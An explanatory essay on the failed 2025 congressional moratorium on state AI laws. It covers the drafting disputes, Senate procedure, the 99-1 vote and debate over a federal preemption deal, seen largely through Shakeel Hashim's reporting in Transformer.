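# Shakeel Hashim on the Proposed Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws

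## What was the moratorium, and who wanted it?

The moratorium on state AI laws was a clause that Republicans in the US House of Representatives wrote into President Trump's 2025 budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have stopped states, counties and cities from enforcing their own rules on artificial intelligence for ten years. The House passed the bill with the clause in May. The Senate rewrote the clause and then, on 1 July, struck it by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again later that year through the annual defence bill. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist in London, followed both attempts in his newsletter Transformer. He reported who was pushing for them and argued about how they would affect the AI industry and its critics.

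When Hashim opened Transformer to the public, he told readers that he firmly believed AI needed regulation and that he used to advise many AI safety organisations on their communications. He has been an editor at the Economist and head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, part of a charitable movement that takes the risks of advanced AI seriously. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds AI safety work and advocacy. In September 2025, in Transformer's *What Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would actually do*, Hashim disclosed that his publisher also receives money from the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. The institute lobbied against the moratorium. Transformer's policy is that funders neither choose nor review its stories. Other writers joined when Transformer relaunched that same month, so only the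 later pieces he signed are his.

### Why the states were making the rules

Under the US Constitution, federal law preempts, or overrides, state law where the two conflict or where Congress intends to be the only regulator in a field. Congress often uses preemption to replace many state rules with one national rule, as it did with food labels in 1990. But it had almost no federal rules to replace the states' AI laws, and no general AI statute. Trump had signed one relevant law that same May, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires internet platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, including AI-generated ones.

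Meanwhile, state legislatures had passed dozens of laws on deepfakes, the imitation of artists and algorithmic discrimination. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered digital privacy the closest precedent. By its account, states acted on privacy because Congress had not, Republicans in Congress then pushed to override the states, and the federal bills failed because of the dispute over preemption.

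The most contested state bill on advanced AI was California's SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after intense pressure from the industry and prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi. *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) gives the views of eight specialists. One of them, Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports, thought the moratorium was mostly a response to SB 1047 and a set of state bills on biased decision systems.

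### What the House text would have done

Section 43201(c) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1* would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". States could still have passed AI laws, and existing ones would have remained law, but officials could not have enforced them until 2035.

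The moratorium was attached to a $500 million appropriation for the Commerce Department to modernise its computer systems with commercial AI. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass the Senate by simple majority but requires each clause to have some connection with money. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said the moratorium protected the investment from state laws.

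The drafters defined their terms broadly. An AI system was "any data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that runs wholly or partly on AI. An automated decision system was any process derived from statistics, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another of the specialists in Hendrix, pointed out that this would cover meeting-scheduling software. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that supported the moratorium, agreed that the definition of AI arguably covered advanced spreadsheets. He thought this breadth did little harm, because in practice the test would be whether a state law singled out AI.

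The exceptions determined whether that was the test. The House text exempted laws whose main purpose is to remove obstacles to AI, as well as generally applicable laws, meaning those that treat AI the same way as other systems with comparable functions. It also exempted any provision that carries a criminal penalty. The House added this last exception shortly before the floor vote, partly to protect the enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material.

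Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union found a flaw in the drafting. The House had joined the first two tests with "and". Read literally, the clause exempted a state law only if it treated AI no differently from other technology and was mainly intended to promote AI. An ordinary consumer-protection law meets the first condition but not the second, so the moratorium would have suspended it wherever it applied to AI. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who championed the clause in the House, insisted that states would remain free to enforce laws that did not target AI.

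Venzke was right about the grammar. A court might still have sided with Obernolte, because under the literal reading the exception for general laws would cover almost nothing, and judges tend to avoid such readings. Settling the question would have taken litigation. In June, the Senate Commerce Committee published a version that expressly allowed "tech-neutral" state laws.

Three existing laws show what the moratorium would and would not have blocked. Iskandar Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group critical of the moratorium, examined each one in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (2025).

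Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is the clearest case. It requires developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to carry out impact assessments and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Because the act singles out AI for paperwork and civil liability, it fits none of the moratorium's exceptions. Its main provisions were due to take effect in February 2026, so the moratorium would have suspended them before anyone had to comply. Colorado could still have used its ordinary civil rights law against an employer whose software rejected applicants because of their race, but it could not have enforced the act's requirement to look for such discrimination beforehand.

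Virginia's law on synthetic content, passed in March 2025, makes it a crime to use deepfakes for fraud or defamation and lets the person depicted sue for damages. The House text would have left the criminal provision in force, but Haykel judged that it might have removed the right to sue.

It was unclear whether the moratorium would cover Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects a person's voice and likeness against AI imitation. The legislature had passed the act as an amendment to an older law on the right of publicity. The amendment on its own regulated AI, but the statute as a whole was arguably a general law, and a court could have looked at either. The uncertainty mattered politically because Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee cited the act as a reason to oppose the moratorium.

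Bills like SB 1047 raised no such question, since they apply only to AI developers. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted at least 200 state laws that the moratorium would have blocked, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Such a count depends on how one interprets the doubtful cases. Haykel's review includes many of these, such as several laws on children's social media feeds that he rated as only "possibly" void.

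Guthrie's committee published the clause on 11 May and voted 29 to 24 to advance it on 14 May, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The IAPP also reported that Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to have the clause removed before the floor vote, but the Rules Committee turned her down. The full House passed the budget bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May. That vote is weak evidence of support for the moratorium, because members were voting on a bill about taxes and spending.

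### The idea and the case for it

*Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely in Obsolete, traces the proposal's origins. It seems to go back to May 2024, when Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, proposed a "learning period moratorium" on AI regulation in a blog post. R Street's funders include Google and Amazon. In December 2024 a bipartisan House task force, which Obernolte co-chaired, floated preemption together with a strong federal standard. Early in 2025 the Trump administration asked for comments on its planned AI strategy, and several companies responded by asking the federal government to override state laws.

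Thierer and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier gave the fullest defence of the House clause in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025). Legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, nearly all of them in the states. A company that offers an AI service online offers it in every state, so it would have to follow up to fifty sets of rules. Start-ups, unlike large firms, often cannot absorb the cost. Frazier and Thierer cited pending bills in New York and Illinois, each with its own reporting duties and outside audits. Supporters added that the United States could not risk slowing its AI companies down while competing with China.

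Obernolte also argued that states that write their own frameworks grow attached to them and then resist any national law that would replace them. He blamed this for the failure of federal privacy legislation and wanted to prevent it from happening with AI.

Parts of this case are weaker than they look. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, responded to the figure of 1,000 bills by pointing out that most state bills never become law. When Lovely publicly asked supporters to name two state AI laws that a company could not obey at the same time, Chilson replied that state legislation contained 57 different definitions of AI. Having so many definitions no doubt costs money, but it does not mean that any two laws conflict. New York's bill, the RAISE Act, was a poor example of a burden on start-ups, because its sponsors said it covered only companies that had spent over $100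 million on computing power to train advanced models. However, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thought its wording put smaller firms at risk. Lovely also noted that China had been closing the gap with the United States despite regulating AI more strictly.

The main objection, from the right as well as the left, was that Congress offered no rules of its own in exchange. The Heritage Foundation, the conservative think tank behind Project 2025, complained that the clause would override state efforts "with no federal safeguards to replace them", in a statement collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*. Obernolte himself had told a conference in February 2025 that "we can't preempt something with nothing."

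Frazier and Thierer replied that general law on fraud, discrimination and defective products would still apply to AI, and that Congress had removed state rules without writing new ones before. They cited the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which barred states from shutting out telephone competitors, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped discriminatory taxes on online commerce. These examples weaken Lovely's claim that preemption without replacement had practically never happened, but the comparison to the moratorium is limited. Telecommunications already had a federal regulator in 1996, and the 1998 act dealt only with taxes. AI had no federal regulator, and the House clause covered nearly every kind of rule a state might aim at it.

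### The backers, and how Hashim reported them

Hashim first covered the clause on 16 May, in Transformer's *The flywheels are spinning*, as one item in a weekly digest. He briefly reported the views of four supporters. NetChoice, a tech trade association, called the moratorium "commendable". Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, backed the idea. Obernolte said it was necessary for American dominance in AI. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, doubted that it would survive the Senate's budget rules but promised a similar provision in a bill of his own.

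Polis's support was qualified. He had signed the Colorado AI Act only a year earlier, with a statement of reservations. His spokesman told the IAPP that he was "generally supportive" of a moratorium "to give Congress a chance to figure this out" and arrive at a national solution. He wanted the pause to lead to federal legislation, but the House text did not require Congress to legislate. Obernolte later settled for less. In June 2026, Insurance Journal (2026) reported, he released a draft that would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models but leave them free to regulate how AI is used. His partner on the draft was Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had attacked the moratorium at a hearing the year before.

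Hashim credited other people's reporting for his account of the companies' lobbying. The 16 May issue referred readers to "a good piece" in Politico on how OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied hard for "something like this". That vague phrase fits Politico's other findings, as reported by Obsolete, that "nobody quite knows what to ask for" and that the industry disagreed about how strong federal rules should be.

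Around 20 June, in Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*, Hashim summarised a Financial Times report that lobbyists for "Meta, Google, Microsoft, and Meta" were pushing for the moratorium. One "Meta" should be "Amazon", as Lovely's account of the same report lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*, which also summarises the report, names Amazon and Google and adds that the head of INCOMPAS, a trade association to which all four companies belong, had lobbied for the proposal.

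A week later Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that the American Edge Project, a lobbying group that Meta funds, was making a "seven-figure ad buy" in support. This was also second-hand, as the group had given the figure to Punchbowl News, a Washington outlet. In the same issue, Hashim argued that a decade without state AI laws "certainly does not reflect situational awareness" about how powerful AI might become. His first-hand reporting in June was an interview with the law professor Gabriel Weil about the Senate's budget rules. His account of who wanted the moratorium therefore comes from other reporters' work, and is reliable except for one wrong name.

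The companies' submissions to the White House, which Lovely compared, can be set beside what they did once the clause existed.

| Company | Request to the White House, early 2025 | Conduct in May and June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Override state laws that conflict with the administration's agenda | Lobbied for the moratorium; funds the American Edge Project |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Override state restrictions on model development | Treated it as a top priority; Marc Andreessen shared posts in favour |
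| Google | Override, with a national framework for the most capable models | Lobbied for it |
| OpenAI | Override, with a purely voluntary national framework | Its chief lobbyist posted in support of preemption |
| Amazon | Complained of a "patchwork" without asking for override | Lobbied for it |
| Microsoft | Did not mention override | Lobbied for it |
| Anthropic | Did not mention override | Lobbied against it |

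Most of the companies had asked for less than the House gave them, or at least for a federal measure to go with it. They also avoided publicly associating themselves with the moratorium. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) found that they had mostly left the lobbying to trade groups such as INCOMPAS and the US Chamber of Commerce, and named Meta and Andreessen Horowitz as the firms for which the ban was a top priority. A tech lobbyist told Lovely that the clause was a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz rather than the big companies, who wanted it but feared looking greedy. This account deserves some caution because the lobbyist was anonymous and opposed the moratorium, but it agrees with Bloomberg's account and the written requests.

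Administration officials also supported the moratorium. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, called it the "correct small government position", and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick campaigned for it on social media.

Anthropic was the exception among the leading AI developers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an article in the New York Times in early June. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* described this as taking the company's fight public. Amodei had some sympathy with the wish for simpler rules, but called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". Without a federal plan, he wrote, it would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". He objected to preempting state laws without a federal replacement, which left room for a federal law that did replace them. Anthropic also belonged to TechNet, a trade group that had suggested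 its own moratorium to the White House. That moratorium would apply only to state laws on developing the most capable models and would last until national standards were in place.

In the same issue, Hashim relayed a report that the White House was annoyed with Anthropic for lobbying against two of its policies, the moratorium and a deal to supply advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates. It is hard to tell how much of the annoyance was about the moratorium.

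## Why did the Senate strike it 99 to 1, and whose victory was it?

The Senate's rules were the moratorium's first obstacle. Republicans held 53 seats and could pass a reconciliation bill without the usual 60 votes, but the Byrd rule keeps provisions without a real budgetary effect out of such bills. The Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advises on whether a provision complies. On 16 May Hashim wrote in Transformer that the House clause "seems unlikely to make it past" the rule.

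### Fitting a ban into a budget bill

Cruz's committee published its own version on 5 June. It added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a federal fund of about $42.5 billion for broadband in the states, and made compliance with the moratorium a condition of the funding. Inside Global Tech (2025), a law-firm blog, explained that the House's blanket ban would probably have broken the Byrd rule, whereas a condition on federal spending had a better chance of complying with it.

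The new text was carelessly drafted. The Center for American Progress found that, on a plain reading, it still contained a free-standing ban that would have applied to every state, including those that turned the money down. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, noticed the same thing and asked whether it was a mistake. Gabriel Weil, the law professor Hashim interviewed for Transformer, called the new money "a fig leaf" and expected the parliamentarian to reject this version too, though he was less sure than he had been about the House text.

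The parliamentarian cleared the provision on the weekend of 21 June, so Weil was wrong. Within days she reopened her review because senators disagreed about how much money was at stake. Cruz said only the new $500 million depended on the moratorium, while Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on his committee, said states could lose their share of the whole fund. Cruz relabelled the moratorium a "voluntary" and "temporary pause", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025). Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reported that she accepted it on 27 June on condition that it applied only to the new money.

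That did not end the argument. Bullock and Arnold (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal think tank, had pointed out in *The AI Moratorium* that one subsection tied only new money to the moratorium, but another let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds" from any state that broke it, without specifying that these had to come from the new grants. A state that accepted a small share of the $500 million and later enforced an AI law in violation of the moratorium could therefore lose its entire broadband grant.

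Cruz's office more or less conceded this. Its position on 30 June was that taking the money was voluntary and that only states that took it could lose their older funds (Neenan, 2025, *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*). Cruz and Cantwell still disagreed about whether a state could safely refuse. Cantwell thought Commerce Secretary Lutnick could withhold approval of a state's broadband plan until the state took the money.

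Hashim had called the narrowing "a win for advocates" in Transformer on 27 June, because California and New York might now decide that regulating AI was worth the lost money. The sums involved support his view, since $500 million is only about $10 million a state. The win was less complete if Cantwell was right about Lutnick's powers.

States that did take the money faced a further danger. Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that companies could probably sue to block those states' AI laws directly, whatever the Commerce Department did. They thought this also broke the Byrd rule, because a private right to sue is not a condition of a grant.

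| Version | Length | How it bound the states | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| House text, 22 May | 10 years | Flat ban on enforcing AI laws | Cruz's committee replaced it |
| Senate text, 5 June | 10 years | Condition on BEAD money, apparently with a separate ban on all states | Parliamentarian cleared the provision, then reopened her review |
| Revised Senate text, 25 June | 10 years | Condition on a new $500 million; older funds in dispute | Parliamentarian accepted it on 27 June if limited to the new money |
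| Blackburn-Cruz text, 29 June | 5 years | Same condition, with carve-outs for child safety and creators' likenesses | Blackburn withdrew on 30 June |

### Counting the opponents

Cruz was losing Republican support while he was satisfying the parliamentarian. In early June 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, asked Congress to drop the provision. On 6 June Hashim offered "one tentative thought", that lawmakers might regret proposing it, given the uproar and the new coalitions. The House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, came out against it the following week, as did Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida. Later in the month 17 Republican governors signed a protest letter organised by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. A poll by the conservative Institute for Family Studies, which PYMNTS reported, found that Americans opposed the moratorium by three to one and Trump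 voters by two to one.

On 13 June, Hashim went further, writing in Transformer's *Can Alexandr Wang save Meta?* that Republicans no longer had a Senate majority for the provision. He named five opponents: Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, Rick Scott of Florida and Angela Paxton. Paxton is a Texas state senator and has no vote in the US Senate. Without her, four defections would leave 49 Republicans for the provision and, if all 47 Democrats opposed it, 51 senators against. That is exactly the number needed to pass an amendment striking it, since a tie would defeat the amendment, so Hashim's conclusion holds despite his mistake.

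It also assumed that a senator who complained about the provision would vote with the Democrats to remove it. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, still expected some version to stay in the bill. By 27 June Hashim was more careful. He listed Blackburn, Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky as opponents, and described Scott, Johnson and Kevin Cramer as dissatisfied and Jim Banks and John Curtis as unsure. He said only that an amendment might pass.

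Blackburn, the most prominent of these, had privately offered Cruz a two-year pause earlier that week, according to Axios (2025). It would have exempted existing state AI laws, civil lawsuits and rules on children's online safety. Her spokeswoman said Blackburn still opposed the provision as it stood.

### The last two days

On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium from ten years to five. Their text exempted several kinds of state law, including laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image or voice. Blackburn agreed partly because she thought it would make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to a Politico report that Hashim cited.

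At 9:55 that night, LawAI published *The AI Moratorium*, in which Arnold and Bullock (2025) showed that the exemption protected the listed laws only if they addressed AI without "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects artists from AI imitation, probably failed this test because it falls almost entirely on AI companies. Arnold and Bullock considered whether the condition applied only to the last item on the list, the common law. They rejected that reading because of the position of a comma, and because the common law is general law made by judges and so the item least likely to single out AI. They also warned that the condition could remove protection from general laws, such as those on facial recognition, that earlier versions had left alone.

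Supporters disagreed. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* dismissed the loophole as a scare and predicted the opposite problem, that states would disguise AI rules as general laws, but it offered no competing reading of the sentence. Arnold and Bullock made the stronger textual argument, and companies could have gone to court with even a weak case for the loophole.

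On Monday, advocacy groups circulated the analysis to Senate leaders. Hashim, meanwhile, took the deal as settled and posted on Twitter that the "AI safety ecosystem" should reckon with how it "keeps losing every single major policy fight."

Others were lobbying Blackburn from the right. *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Nguyen's article for The Verge, reconstructs the day. At 8 a.m. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, called Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser and *War Room* host, and told him that the compromise was "actually worse than the original". This matches LawAI's warning about general laws, though Davis may have reached that view on his own. They spent hours on air urging viewers to call their senators. By Davis's count, 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts. Bannon also spoke to Blackburn and promised her his audience's support if she backed out.

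At about 6 p.m. Bannon announced that she had. Two hours later she confirmed it, saying the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." At 9 p.m. she filed an amendment with Cantwell to strike the whole provision, and Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, signed on. Cruz told a reporter that the night was young. His side hoped for a public endorsement from Trump, who had reportedly blessed the compromise, but Davis was urging the president and his staff to stay out of it, and Trump made no statement.

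Cruz gave up shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that Cruz told the Senate Trump had considered the compromise "a terrific agreement", and that he blamed "outside interests" for its collapse. Cruz then backed Blackburn's amendment and proposed adopting it by voice vote, which leaves no record of individual positions. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, according to Axios (2025). The Senate Press Gallery (2025) logged the result at 4:24 a.m. as 99 in favour and one against. The vote against came from Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement.

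The tally is poor evidence of what senators thought about the moratorium. Once Cruz, its sponsor, had asked for its removal, a Republican who voted to keep it would have angered its opponents without saving it. Most of the 52 Republicans who voted to strike it had shown no sign of rebelling the day before, although Nguyen took their votes as a demonstration of the populists' power. Judging by the support for Blackburn's amendment before Cruz conceded, the moratorium would probably have lost by a handful of votes. The 47 Democrats, Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Collins made 51, and Johnson, Scott and Cramer might have brought the total to 54. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, later told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that everyone had realised "the votes weren't there."

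Blackburn's reversal made an uncertain vote safe. The declared opponents could have struck the provision without her, but only if all of them had held firm against their own leaders. Hawley had promised an amendment of his own, and Paul told The Texas Tribune (*Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI*) that he would support one. With every Democrat, that made 49 votes. Johnson would have made it 50, but a tie would have failed, as it did for three other amendments that night. Scott would have made it 51. Some opponents had objected to a ten-year ban and might have accepted five years with exemptions, particularly if Blackburn, the best-known critic, had told them that her concerns had been met. Collins might have supplied a spare vote, but she signed on only after Blackburn had changed sides.

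### Hashim's argument about who won

Three days after the vote, in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, Hashim admitted that he had "hilariously" misjudged the fight but still defended a version of his original point. He accepted that AI safety groups, which focus mainly on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, had won something, though he doubted that the win showed they had much influence.

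Hashim concluded that the vote was a victory for "anti-tech groups" but not particularly for AI safety. Blackburn was willing to compromise when she believed that laws on child safety and creators' likenesses would survive, and she backed out only when she learned that they might not. Many of the groups on her side also cared mainly about child safety and other near-term harms. Hashim thought that safety groups could win when more powerful actors wanted the same thing, but that those actors often would not.

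The claim that Blackburn was willing to deal is well supported. Her earlier two-year offer exempted existing AI laws, but New York's RAISE Act was still awaiting the governor's signature and California had no successor to SB 1047 in force. She was prepared to block new laws of this kind for two years, and later for five.

Her reasons for leaving were less clear-cut than Hashim implies with "only." In her statement, she also demanded that Congress pass the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law before it restrained the states, and better-drafted carve-outs would not have met that demand. She was under pressure from governors, House Republicans, child-safety advocates and Bannon's audience, though her office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her. Still, none of her published reasons concerned catastrophic risk, so this does little to weaken Hashim's argument.

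His description of the wider opposition also holds up. Cantwell's office collected 13 statements against the deal in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, from groups including a children's media group, a dockworkers' union, screenwriters, road-safety campaigners and a church ministry. None mentioned catastrophic risk. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Hashim counted among the safety groups, objected in defense of the ELVIS Act and laws protecting children. Cantwell's staff chose the statements, and groups trying to move Blackburn had every reason to focus on her concerns. But conservatives gave similar reasons elsewhere. In AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), Adam Thierer, who first proposed the moratorium, said Republican "animus surrounding Big Tech" had made the difference.

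Safety groups nevertheless played a large part in the defeat. Hashim credited Encode, an AI policy group, along with Americans for Responsible Innovation and LawAI, and thought Blackburn might not have changed her mind without them. LawAI analyzed the loophole in detail. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), advocates had earlier warned that the full broadband fund was at risk, which brought more scrutiny from the parliamentarian. But Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute told Nguyen that events had gone "basically" as Bannon and Davis described them. His account carries some weight because a safety group had an incentive to claim more of the credit.

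The two accounts are compatible. Safety groups found the flaw in the deal, and people with more influence over Republican senators made the deal politically dangerous. The outcome also gave the safety groups what they needed, since states remained free to pass laws on the most capable models. But Hashim's argument is about how much power these groups would have on their own, and the vote offers little evidence that they would have much.

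Some people on the right did worry about advanced AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said in June that she would not vote for "the development of Skynet and the rise of the machines", a reference to the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. She admitted that she had voted for the House bill without knowing the moratorium was in it. Her threat to vote no mattered because the House had passed that bill by a single vote and would have to approve the Senate's changes. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, planned advertisements for conservative audiences about AI "going rogue".

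This is the best evidence against Hashim's reading, but it is weak. Greene had no vote in the Senate, and in the same remarks she also raised concerns about states' rights and the seizure of private property. There is no sign that the advertisements influenced any senator.

### Would a narrower moratorium have passed?

To illustrate his argument, Hashim bet that the moratorium would have passed if it had covered only "SB-1047-style regulation focused on tackling extreme risks". He gave no vote count.

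A narrower text would have removed most of the reasons opponents gave. Blackburn could have kept her laws for children and musicians. John Cornyn of Texas, who worried about his state's new AI law, might have been less concerned. Unions, child-safety groups and many attorneys general would have had little reason to mobilise. Democrats might not have voted as a bloc, since Nancy Pelosi and other prominent Democrats had opposed SB 1047. Cruz needed only 50 votes to defeat an amendment, and he was probably one to four short.

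But the states' rights objection would have remained. Hawley, Paul and Greene could have raised it against any ban, narrow or broad, and Greene's fear of Skynet applies most to the laws a narrow ban would target. To pass the Byrd rule, a narrow ban would also have had to be a condition on the same $500 million, so California and New York, the states most likely to pass such laws, could have refused the money and regulated anyway. Hashim would probably have won his bet in the Senate, with the House less certain, but the moratorium that passed might have stopped very little.

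### How others read the result

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #58* attributed Blackburn's reversal to reported approaches from "Steve Bannon and others" and claimed no victory for its own side. It also noted, as Hashim had, that the final version would have cost states little to defy.

Hashim quoted Jason Hausenloy, who thought the moratorium might prove "one of the big strategic missteps" in the politics of advanced AI because it had "awakened a new, populist coalition." Thierer, whom Hashim also quoted, agreed about the coalition and was alarmed by it. He thought Trump and his allies in the technology industry might have lost control of a movement "hell-bent on destroying a digital technology sector."

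That reading is compatible with Hashim's, since a populist movement against technology companies need not care about catastrophic risk. He returned to the problem in 2026 in *AI populism's safety problem*, where he wrote that populism might be the only way for existential risk "to get a look-in at all", but that it would work only with a durable coalition that cared about both catastrophic and near-term harms. He thought the foundations for such a coalition looked shaky.

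## Should AI safety groups have traded state laws for a federal deal?

By the autumn of 2025, the moratorium's supporters were looking for another way to get preemption through Congress. Two writers suggested that AI safety groups bargain with them. Congress would regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and in return the groups would accept the loss of state AI laws on other subjects too. Hashim called this "a terrible idea".

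### What Ball and Leicht proposed

In early October, Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, published a draft bill in *Be It Enacted*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. It would require companies that spend heavily on AI research to disclose how they test for and reduce severe risks. Companies with widely used language models would have to publish a model specification, which describes how they intend a model to behave, and explain any changes they make for children. The bill would let companies choose their own safety measures.

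In exchange, states could not pass laws for three years that targeted AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. General laws on fraud, privacy or civil rights would still apply to AI, and states could still decide how their schools or therapists use it. Unlike the restriction on states, the federal duties would be permanent.

Ball defended the bill on its merits. He thought AI was too new for most legislation and that courts could already compensate people it harmed. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, made the political argument a week later in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*. He expected AI to become a mainstream political issue, with voters caring most about jobs and children. Unions and child-safety groups had readily joined AI safety groups against the moratorium because it threatened everyone's preferred laws,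 but Leicht doubted they would help pass a law on catastrophic risk. A union worried about jobs can support a bill that deals only with jobs, and if someone adds a frontier safety clause, negotiators can drop it without upsetting many voters.

Leicht thought money would make matters worse. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, had just launched Leading the Future with $100 million. It is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Its model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, known for ending the careers of politicians who opposed the industry. Leicht imagined Leading the Future calling congressional offices, mentioning its budget and listing groups to avoid. Few members would dare to shun child-safety groups, but many could stop talking to AI safety groups without consequence.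 The groups' own allies might then start leaving them out of meetings.

Leicht therefore wanted a deal before the 2026 midterm elections, and a better one than Ball's. Ball's safety terms mostly copied SB 53, a transparency law California had just passed, and Leicht did not think safety groups would risk their alliances for something they already had. He suggested adding light testing of models before release, or some regulation of the companies themselves. He thought the talks would have to start in private. He wrote in *A Coalition For The Future* that the "grand bargain" had dominated backroom conversations at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, and that few people he met there would have refused it.

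### Hashim's reply

Hashim responded later that month in *A deal not worth making*, published in Transformer. He treated Ball and Leicht as if they held the same position, though the argument about allies and super PACs was Leicht's.

He thought the threat from super PACs was exaggerated. He attributed Fairshake's influence mostly to marketing and considered the evidence that it had swung elections weak. This only partly answers Leicht, who was describing a threat, because a politician who believes the marketing will still avoid the people on the list. But politicians will keep believing the threat only if it occasionally leads to a visible defeat, so the 2026 elections would matter to both arguments.

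Hashim's point about votes was stronger. Supporters had failed to find 50 senators for the moratorium, and outside budget reconciliation they would need 60, including at least seven Democrats. Everyone accepted that a deal would need a carve-out for child safety. Democrats would ask for more, and Hashim expected each further carve-out to lose Republicans, so that no version would have enough support from both parties. LawAI also doubted that anyone could write a deal acceptable to the industry and to all the groups on the other side. Leicht answered that negotiators could add something for one or two reluctant lawmakers and leave child safety to separate bills. He admitted that Congress might still pass nothing, but thought the attempt worthwhile because it might stop the two camps from spending money fighting each other.

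Hashim and Leicht differed most over allies. Hashim agreed that other concerns would probably drown out frontier safety, and concluded that safety groups would need their allies all the more. He thought abandoning those allies would confirm the accusation that the groups were in league with the industry, and nobody would join them in the next fight. Leicht replied that loyalty to a coalition does not by itself produce laws. He also thought groups could avoid an open breach by voicing "mild alibi reservations" in public while telling congressional offices that they would not fight the deal, but he had published this plan, which would have made it hard to keep secret.

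Hashim did want some federal law soon. His counter-offer would impose transparency duties on frontier developers, formally authorise the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced models for the government, and perhaps create a testing regime. States would give up their laws on those issues only.

The Carnegie Endowment's history of preemption supports this kind of offer. Congress has usually replaced the state rules it removes, and major preemption laws have usually been bipartisan. Such laws are most likely when an industry fears the growing number of state requirements more than any single federal rule. The weakness of the October 2025 counter-offer was that the industry would have accepted permanent federal regulation to escape very little state regulation. California had only just passed its frontier law, New York's was waiting for a signature, and the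 state laws that companies complained about most would have stayed in force.

### Whose strength was it?

In July, Hashim called success "rather distant" where AI safety groups had no allies. In October, he told these groups that they were negotiating from "a position of strength" because voters were worried about AI and wanted it regulated, and because the moratorium had fallen short of 50 votes. These reasons show that the wider opposition was strong, but not that many voters or senators wanted the particular laws that safety groups wanted.

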